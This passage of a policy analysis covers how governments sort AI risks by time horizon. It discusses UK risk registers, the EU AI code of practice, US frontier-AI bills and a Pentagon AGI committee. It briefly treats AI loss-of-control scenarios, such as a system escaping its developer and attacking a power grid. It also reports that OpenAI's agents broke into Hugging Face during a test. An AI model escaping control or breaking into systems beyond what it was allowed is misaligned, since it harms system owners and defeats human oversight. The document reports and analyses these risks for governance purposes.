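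Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument as a chain of premises, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present harm. They found little support for these claims. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, since a rule that makes developers clean biased training data may do nothing about extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples.

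### The case for working on both

Price, a philosopher, asks why anyone should have to choose. He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, and many AI researchers give far higher probabilities.

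A standard objection to rules like this is that, if tiny probabilities count, somebody can block almost any activity by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts the point but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities under discussion are not tiny. His rule is a persuasive reason to keep looking at a risk, but it gives much less help to a minister who already agrees that both problems are real and has to divide twelve posts between them.

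Sætra and Danaher come closer to answering that. They recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact and responds in proportion. It can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company might prevent spills this year while planning to replace a business model that will not survive the move away from carbon. Similarly, a government could acknowledge the risk of extinction from AI and still tolerate it for now. The grid has no axis for time, so a risk can't be left out just because it is distant. But Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to use the grid, because they see the choice of which risks to measure as political from the start.

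Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two sides cooperate without settling their argument. They borrow a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. It suits cases where the disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way. For AI they suggest four areas:

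- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- global rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation
- limits on technology that lets the powerful covertly shape how people think and behave

Someone worried about today's propaganda and someone worried about a future government that fixes its values permanently could both support the last of these. Stix and Maas fear that open quarrels would lead policymakers to see researchers as competing interest groups. They think a similar split reduced nanotechnology researchers' influence in the early 2000s.

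They acknowledge the drawbacks. The agreement can break when AI changes, and it may cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. The parties may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. A shared policy also doesn't settle staffing, because an office that enforces disinformation rules might never look at the long-term danger that persuaded half of the rules' supporters.

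### The survey experiments

Some of this dispute is about facts, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States that June.

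In each study, three groups of participants read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. They then asked participants whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

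People who read headlines about extinction mostly did not become less concerned about immediate harms, though they should have if distant risks distract people. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in Study 1, but the evidence for such a rise was weak in Study 3.

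One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in Study 3, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated only one statement of each kind.

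People consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But the question covered the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could have given it a low score without doubting that it would happen.

The experiments measured what members of the public said soon after reading a few headlines, not what governments did with staff or money, and the two could easily differ. A respondent can give high scores to both bias and extinction, but an agency that moves three of its ten specialists to distant risks has seven left for everything else. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

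Some commentators have gone further. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

A proper test for institutions would follow an agency's budget and staff before and after it took on distant risks, and compare it with a similar agency that did not. The evidence so far is more indirect, and some of it suggests that present harms lose attention for other reasons. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports published by US state AI committees. The reports consistently emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and much of their discussion of risks was cursory. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests, but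 does not test, that companies and academics choose which threats to work on partly because of legal duties, commercial interest and how easy a threat is to identify. If it is right, a present harm that is hard to identify, such as damage to users' mental health, can be neglected even when nobody is discussing extinction.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes an assumption that both sides usually share, that everyday harms and existential risks are different things. She defines an existential risk as the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The risk is *decisive* if it would come about through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a badly chosen goal. It is *accumulative* if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until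 some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals have exploited insecure household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer believe anything officials say refuse to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The harm comes from separate AI systems that each damage a few parts of society, and each kind of damage makes the next harder to absorb.

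There are at least two defensible answers to when such a risk would arrive. It could be here already, since deepfakes and surveillance do serious harm now, or it could be decades away, if the harm that matters is the final collapse. A forecaster could put a probability distribution on the date of the collapse, but that date would depend partly on when a trigger happened to occur, and the best time to act would have been long before. Kasirzadeh calls the time axis of her diagram "purely illustrative" and leaves open how anyone would identify the critical thresholds.

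Sorting by date therefore splits an accumulative risk among institutions. A privacy regulator gets the surveillance, a cybersecurity agency gets the insecure devices and a labour ministry gets the unemployment, all treated as present problems. A foresight body may get the collapse. None of them is responsible for how these problems interact, though Kasirzadeh locates the existential danger in that interaction. She would keep central, international control for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of sector regulators that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

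One weakness of the hypothesis is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that damage spreads than that it would be permanent. Critics may also say that nobody can track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the monitoring would work. Even if collapse is very unlikely, some institution still needs to be responsible for slow harms that reinforce one another. The British government has a separate category, chronic risks, for long-term pressures of roughly this kind.

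## How the United Kingdom's risk registers divide risks by time

The British system is the best-documented case of a government applying explicit time rules to its risks. Ministries and local emergency planners use its central document, the *National Security Risk Assessment*, a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The public version is the *National Risk Register*, and the government published the latest edition (UK government, 2026) on 14 July 2026. A third document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025, covers long-term pressures, including AI.

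Officials separate sudden emergencies from gradual pressures, and they fix how many years ahead to look when they estimate how likely an emergency is. Neither of these rules requires the kind of full horizon estimate that AI forecasters produce. A five-year likelihood is a single point from such an estimate, giving the chance that an event will happen within five years but not the chance that it will happen later.

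### How a risk gets a category, a score and an owner

Every government department has to identify and analyse risks, and the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat oversees the process. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local services review the results. The 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, all of which could have a national impact.

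Officials then decide whether a risk is acute or chronic. An *acute risk* is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A *chronic risk* is a continuous, longer-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way of life. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples of chronic risks. The distinction depends on how the harm unfolds, not how far away it is. Climate change is chronic although it is already making severe weather more likely, and a severe solar storm is acute even if the next one doesn't arrive until 2060.

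For each acute risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of consequence, from human welfare to international order. They also score the chance that it will happen within five years for accidents, natural hazards and other unintended risks, or within two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks. The UK government says it uses the shorter period because "malicious threats can change much more quickly".

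| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Officials put the chance of one within five years at 5% to 25%, and they assume up to half the population would fall ill.

Chronic risks get no likelihood score. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (UK government), officials argue that traditional probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, enduring risks. Staff from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They identified 26 chronic risks, although the government is still reviewing its analysis of one of them, end-to-end encryption.

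Every risk also needs an owner, normally a "lead government department". Baroness Neville-Rolfe, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the House of Lords in January 2023 that risk owners were responsible for ensuring investment in their areas (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Neville-Rolfe, 2023). She was replying in a debate on a critical report by a Lords committee.

That report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), describes how the arrangement failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The health department owned the risk. One witness, Charlotte Pickles, said the department's planning was fundamentally flawed and that some other departments had barely planned at all, even for effects everyone could have anticipated.

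The Cabinet Office has since become a co-owner of catastrophic risks. Angela Eagle, the security minister, and Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the rest of the model in July 2026, in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), which they had not yet had the chance to correct. Eagle argued that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, because a separate agency would have to prepare for everything without their specialist knowledge. Her argument is convincing for floods and power cuts, where it is fairly obvious which department knows most, but less so for AI, which could contribute to a bank failure, a disease outbreak and a water shortage, each with a different owner.

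### The assessment period since 2010

According to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, the 2010 National Security Risk Assessment extended the existing approach to 20 years and included events overseas. Officials placed 15 risks in three tiers. The top tier included cyberattacks by other states and an influenza pandemic, and none of the 15 risks was about AI. Although the assessment covered 20 years, ministers described the top tier as their priorities for the next five.

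The period later became much shorter. In the 2017 register, officials rated the likelihood of a pandemic over five years, and by 2021 the National Security Risk Assessment covered only two. Part of the change may be because the 2010 and 2021 assessments had somewhat different purposes. The government used the first to inform a review of defence and security strategy, while Hargreaves called the later version the starting point for all preparedness work. People deciding how many water tankers to keep ready can reasonably look less far ahead than people deciding which warships to build.

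Hargreaves also defended the two-year period as more accurate. The shorter the period, he told the 2021 House of Lords committee, "the more nuanced a story we can construct about the risk". Over a longer period, officials know less about which direction the risk will take. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

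The committee agreed with Vallance. It concluded that looking only two years ahead led officials to underrate chronic and unlikely risks, because little of the harm would fall within that period. It also brought up the "velocity" of a risk, a term from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute for how fast a risk can go from unlikely to likely. Technological risks can change so fast that an assessment is out of date before officials write the next one.

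The committee wanted both a longer period and more frequent updates, because they would deal with different problems. It recommended a five-year period with a reassessment every year, and more often for risks with a high velocity. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most serious risks. Some witnesses went further and proposed a "live" document that officials would revise continually. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed with constant monitoring but thought a regular deadline was still useful because it forces people to act.

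The government adopted part of this. *About the National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office), which introduces the 2023 edition, explains that officials extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years because they could assess these risks with confidence over a longer time. The period for malicious risks stayed at two years. The edition left out chronic risks to make the register easier for emergency planners to use, and the government promised a separate process for them. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the Lords inquiry informed its review of the method.

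Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the 2021 committee, asked Neville-Rolfe in the January 2023 debate whether the government would look beyond five years. She replied that the main focus was on the next five, and offered to discuss the point with him later. The closest thing to the 15-year assessment is a suggested workshop exercise in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in which organisations imagine how a scenario might develop from one year to 20 or more years ahead. The exercise does not commit any department to anything.

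The COVID-19 pandemic is weaker evidence for a longer assessment period than it may seem, because looking 15 years ahead would not have corrected officials' underestimate of deaths. In 2017 they had given both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood over five years, so they had the timing about right. But they had expected a new infectious disease, a category that included coronaviruses, to cause up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021 the United Kingdom had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 as a cause.

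Having two periods also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose that two risks new to the 2026 register, an accidental disruption of the country's data infrastructure and a cyberattack on it, each had a 0.4% chance of happening in any year (an invented figure). The accident would score 3 because it would have a 2% chance over five years, while the attack would score only 2 because it would have a 0.8% chance over two years. Vallance warned in 2021 that calculating likelihood differently for malicious and non-malicious risks could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system".

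### An invented risk that doubles every year

The choice of period matters most for a risk that is growing. An invented risk might have a 0.1% chance of happening in its first year, with the annual chance doubling each year to 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. The chance that it happens within several years is 1 minus the product of the chances that it doesn't happen in each year. For two years, this is 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or about 0.3%. The table compares this risk with one that starts at the same level but grows by half each year.

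| Period | Annual chance doubles | Annual chance grows by half |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.3% (score 2) | 0.25% (score 2) |
| Five years | 3.1% (score 3) | 1.3% (score 3) |
| Ten years | 72% | 11% |

The register has no ten-year period. If it had one, the doubling risk would get the highest score, 5. Over two years the same risk scores 2, and a busy department would have little reason to prioritize it.

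The table also supports Hargreaves. The growth rate doesn't change the score over two or five years, but over ten years it determines whether the risk will probably happen. An official who doesn't know whether a risk is doubling or growing by half can give a defensible five-year score but could only guess at a ten-year one.

Regular reassessment helps because the period moves forward each time. If officials rescored the doubling risk every year and knew its growth rate, a five-year period would first produce a score of 5 at the start of the fifth year. A two-year period would first produce that score at the start of the eighth year, giving three fewer years of warning. By then, there would also be a 12% chance that the event had already happened.

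This is awkward for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which get the two-year period because they are malicious. The government uses the shorter period because such threats change quickly. That is a good reason to distrust a long forecast, but a short period gives the least warning of threats that grow quickly. More frequent updates would partly make up for this, as the 2021 committee suggested, but only if the protection can be built within the period.

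### AI as a chronic risk

British ministers have treated AI as a chronic risk since at least January 2023, when Neville-Rolfe said that AI, like climate change, poses continuous challenges and needs a different response from flooding or terrorism. The 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" as one of its 26 chronic risks. AI was still classed as a chronic risk in July 2026.

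The 2026 register added seven risks (Defence Online, 2026). Four are largely about computers: a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, a disruption of data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. The other three are interference in democracy, serious disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. The UK government mentions AI as making cyberattacks easier to launch.

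The register therefore covers AI's effects as part of other risks. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a water company's pumps, the event would count as a cyberattack on water infrastructure. That makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know how long the water might be off and have little need to know which model was used. But the entries together don't amount to an assessment of AI, because an official could read all of them and still not know whether one advance in AI would make several of these emergencies more likely at once.

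The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is the natural place for that question, but the government updates it less often than the register, which has had new editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In the foreword to the analysis, Pat McFadden, the minister then responsible, writes that every risk in it is evolving "every hour, every day". He calls the document a snapshot and promises a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. AI forecasts can shift by years in much less time. The register, meanwhile, leaves out the part of AI policy where expectations have moved most.

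British officials can act before a new edition of the register comes out. The financial authorities published their response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model two months before the 2026 edition. But local emergency services and many businesses use the register to plan, and most of them have no AI specialists.

### The request to include loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, answered in writing without committing either way. He said that the government keeps all its scenarios under review, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register (*Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis, 2026). The department's register covers security, defence, the economy and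 society, and includes loss of control. Five months later, loss of control was not among the seven additions to the national register.

Some versions of this risk look acute by the government's own definitions. Gradual dependence on AI systems that nobody fully understands would be chronic, but a system that escaped its developer's control and attacked a power grid would be a discrete event needing an emergency response. Kasirzadeh distinguishes accumulative from decisive risks in much the same way. Putting all AI risks in one chronic category hides this difference.

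The length of the assessment period doesn't explain the omission. The five-year period would presumably apply to an unintended loss of control, and if it started in July 2026, it would run to July 2031. Several of the forecasts for highly capable AI fall well within that period. Those forecasts are for capabilities rather than harm, but officials wouldn't have to think loss of control probable, because a 0.2% chance is enough for a likelihood score of 2.

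A better reason for leaving out loss of control is that officials may not be able to score it. The 2021 House of Lords committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks without good statistics. Expert estimates for loss of control could easily span the whole scale from 1 to 5. Officials would also find it hard to write a worst case that a fire chief or hospital manager could prepare for, beyond the power cuts and communications failures already in the register.

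Leaving a risk out of the national register has a drawback, though, because each entry there comes with a scenario and a description of the capabilities needed to respond and recover. Jarvis mentioned no equivalent for the science department's register, and he did not explain what would make the government move a scenario from one register to the other. A minister could satisfy the MP's concern by publishing the conditions for such a move, without estimating a date.

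The science department appears to take the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously. Answering a related question in March, its minister Kanishka Narayan described the government as preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts" on society and national security (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies emerging AI risks, including autonomous capabilities. So specialists in one department are preparing for rapid change while the national documents describe AI as a long-term pressure. Both could be right, because AI may be doing gradual damage and also be capable of sudden harm.

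### Connecting chronic risks to emergencies

The government has recognised that chronic and acute risks affect each other. Under the 2026 guide, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events" whenever officials update the National Security Risk Assessment or the register. The owner of the power-outage risk, for example, would have to consider whether AI makes an attack on the grid more likely, or whether operators' growing reliance on AI would slow recovery.

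This is probably the most useful recent change for AI. It allows a chronic risk to affect a likelihood or impact score, and so a department's plans, without anyone having to decide when AI as a whole will become dangerous. The weakness is that the evidence comes from the owners of individual emergencies. A department with expertise in electricity may know little about AI, and the guide does not say who would check its answer. Owners also have to start from an emergency already on the list, so the rule gives them no obvious way to report a new kind of emergency that AI makes possible.

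The Hazards Forum, a British group concerned with safety and engineering, went further in its evidence to a new Lords inquiry, calling the division between short-term and long-term risk "a false separation" (Hazards Forum, 2026). Making a system more efficient to deal with today's pressures may remove the spare capacity that would protect it from a rare disaster. This is a fair warning, but emergency planners still need a list short enough to use, which is why the government took chronic risks out of the register.

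The National Resilience Committee, which the House of Lords appointed in January 2026, conducted the inquiry and published its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), on 16 November. The committee found the country underprepared and the government apparently complacent. It considered most resilience plans out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, when several could happen together or trigger one another. It also cited a warning from the director of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons.

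The main recommendations in *Are we ready?* concern leadership and testing more than the length of assessment periods. The committee wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a post Eagle had argued against in July, and a law requiring companies and public services to run regular stress tests. A stress test can be useful whenever the emergency comes, since a hospital that has practised working without computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack in 2027 or an ordinary software fault in 2035.

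The committee also criticised the pace of legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to raise security standards, had been in development for more than five years when the report came out, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). That is longer than either period over which officials estimate likelihood. By their own estimate, a cyberattack they judged likely when work on the bill began could have happened before the law existed.

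## What compliance, regulatory and foresight bodies can do, and how a risk passes between them

Supervisors can act within weeks, as the ECB did, but they depend on legislators for their powers, and a new law can take years. Foresight staff can rarely act themselves, so when a risk moves closer, they have to pass it to people who can. AI rules increasingly require someone to give a warning but rarely require anyone to respond to it.

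### Compliance: the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way of meeting those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

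Signing the code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the law behind the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. A one-year grace period from enforcement ended on 2 August 2026, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

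A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. It divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above any its model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework must also describe the protections each tier would require.

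For every risk with tiers, under the code, the company must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, combined forecasts or work with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

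Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of the company's four tiers for cyberattacks. The company might give a 50% chance of having a third-tier model by June 2027. Before that model existed, the AI Office would know when the company expected it and which protections the company thought it would need by then. Few supervisors get this kind of information in advance. Buch, for example, had to judge the threat to banks from models that other companies had already built.

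The estimates may still be of limited use. Each company defines its own tiers, so the AI Office can't directly compare their dates. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", but a company could fill such a section with a careful forecast or a few vague sentences. Under the code, information about future developments is "subject to change", and companies need only make "best efforts" to collect new data for the estimates once a model is on sale.

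Companies have mixed incentives too, because an early date may invite closer inspection and a late one may disappoint investors. The AI Office could check old estimates against what happened, which would at least show which companies forecast badly.

A company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is becoming inadequate. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days. The yearly minimum looks slow given how quickly forecasts changed in 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder by more than half a year between April and August. A large jump in a model's abilities should trigger an earlier review, but the company itself decides whether it has reasonable grounds for one.

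The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report that its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Compliance usually requires evidence of a present problem, but under the code a forecast can also create a duty to act. Companies may use trends in computing power and algorithms when they analyse a risk. They may continue developing or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable, and they must also act if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The code doesn't define "soon", so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether a tier that is nine months away counts.

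The chairs finished the code nine months after the Commission appointed them, whereas the AI Act took over three years. Experts could write the details quickly because legislators had already created the duties by extending the Act to general-purpose models during negotiations. A code of practice can't cover a risk that falls outside a supervisor's existing law.

The code also covers only one step in passing a risk on. It requires a company to inform the AI Office, but doesn't require the AI Office to tell legislators or other supervisors when the estimates shorten. Confidentiality rules may make the AI Office cautious about sharing the information. For example, the ECB would probably want to know if three developers expected to reach a higher cyberattack tier next spring, but the code doesn't ensure that it would find out.

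### Regulation: three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI (the most advanced models). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

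| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system, with approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, blocking releases and limiting how fast capabilities grow |

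The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Its sponsors took the parts on frontier models from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill followed the draft by only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

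The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, had not formally joined it by early December, though he and Trahan were still talking.

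Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would grant the most unusual power. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

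A regulator with such powers could delay a risk as well as prepare for it, which complicates sorting risks by date. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but CAISI could cause one. If legislators then concluded from the later dates that the danger was remote, they might remove the limits that had delayed it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders halting a model almost immediately. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

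The emergency power covers part of the gap, but the secretary can only halt a dangerous model after somebody recognises the danger. If placing evaluators inside companies is among the delayed measures, the secretary would rely largely on what companies chose to share for the first 18 months. CAISI already tests some models before release under agreements with developers, so it would have some testing to build on.

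Hashim and colleagues give a delay only for the SAFE AI Act and call that delay the proposal's biggest problem. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts could also be slow to have much effect, since both depend on independent organisations to do the testing. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier blueprint that would have required building a private system of assessors from scratch. It argued that a government body could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier companies to assess. It also warned that a testing requirement could be enforced only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. A regulator that can test only two models a month has to delay a third or allow its release without testing.

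Some delay is reasonable because CAISI would need time to hire people and write standards, and companies would need time to adapt. Eighteen months is also short by European standards, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began a year after it became law and enforcement began a year after that.

Passing a bill may take longer than putting it into effect. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a month before the end of that Congress. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control Congress, and WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional oversight of AI companies, which doesn't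 require a new statute or the president's signature.

The executive branch can act sooner. A White House group, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. But the next administration could easily drop such a practice, whereas a licensing law would stay in force until Congress changed it.

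Legislators can act without the proof a supervisor needs if they have enough votes, and visible events help them get those votes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the American debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a test. By late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Beyer cited both recent incidents and experts' warnings as reasons for the SAFE AI Act, so forecasts may also have played some part.

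### Foresight: the Pentagon's committee

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, required the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee covers AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Its members are much more senior than the staff of a typical foresight unit. The deputy defense secretary leads it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The law names 11 other posts, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and budgets. The secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

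The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing these advanced systems
- analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", including the chips and infrastructure it would need
- assess how adversaries might develop and use it
- study how it would affect military networks and commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it that covers human control, money and staff
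- propose ways to defend against an adversary's advanced AI

The law lets the committee choose its own methods and sets no standard of proof. It doesn't require a date or a probability, and it doesn't define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a definition from IBM. If the committee's report also leaves the term undefined, a member who believes AGI has already arrived and one who expects it in the 2040s could both sign it.

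The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Unless Congress extends the committee's legal basis, it expires on 31 December 2027, and the department would lose its statutory foresight body at the end of the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

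It is unclear whether the committee has met. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) came out six days after the deadline for setting up the committee. It describes what the law requires but doesn't mention whether the secretary had set the committee up. The law doesn't require the committee to announce its meetings, so the January report may be the first public sign of its work.

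The committee's seniority partly makes up for the usual weakness of foresight bodies. If its members decided that a danger was two years away instead of ten, many of them could change plans in their own parts of the department the next day. But they have no authority outside the department, so they can't license a commercial AI model or tell a bank to patch its software. Officials this senior also have urgent work, which may leave them little time for distant risks.

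### Updates between annual editions

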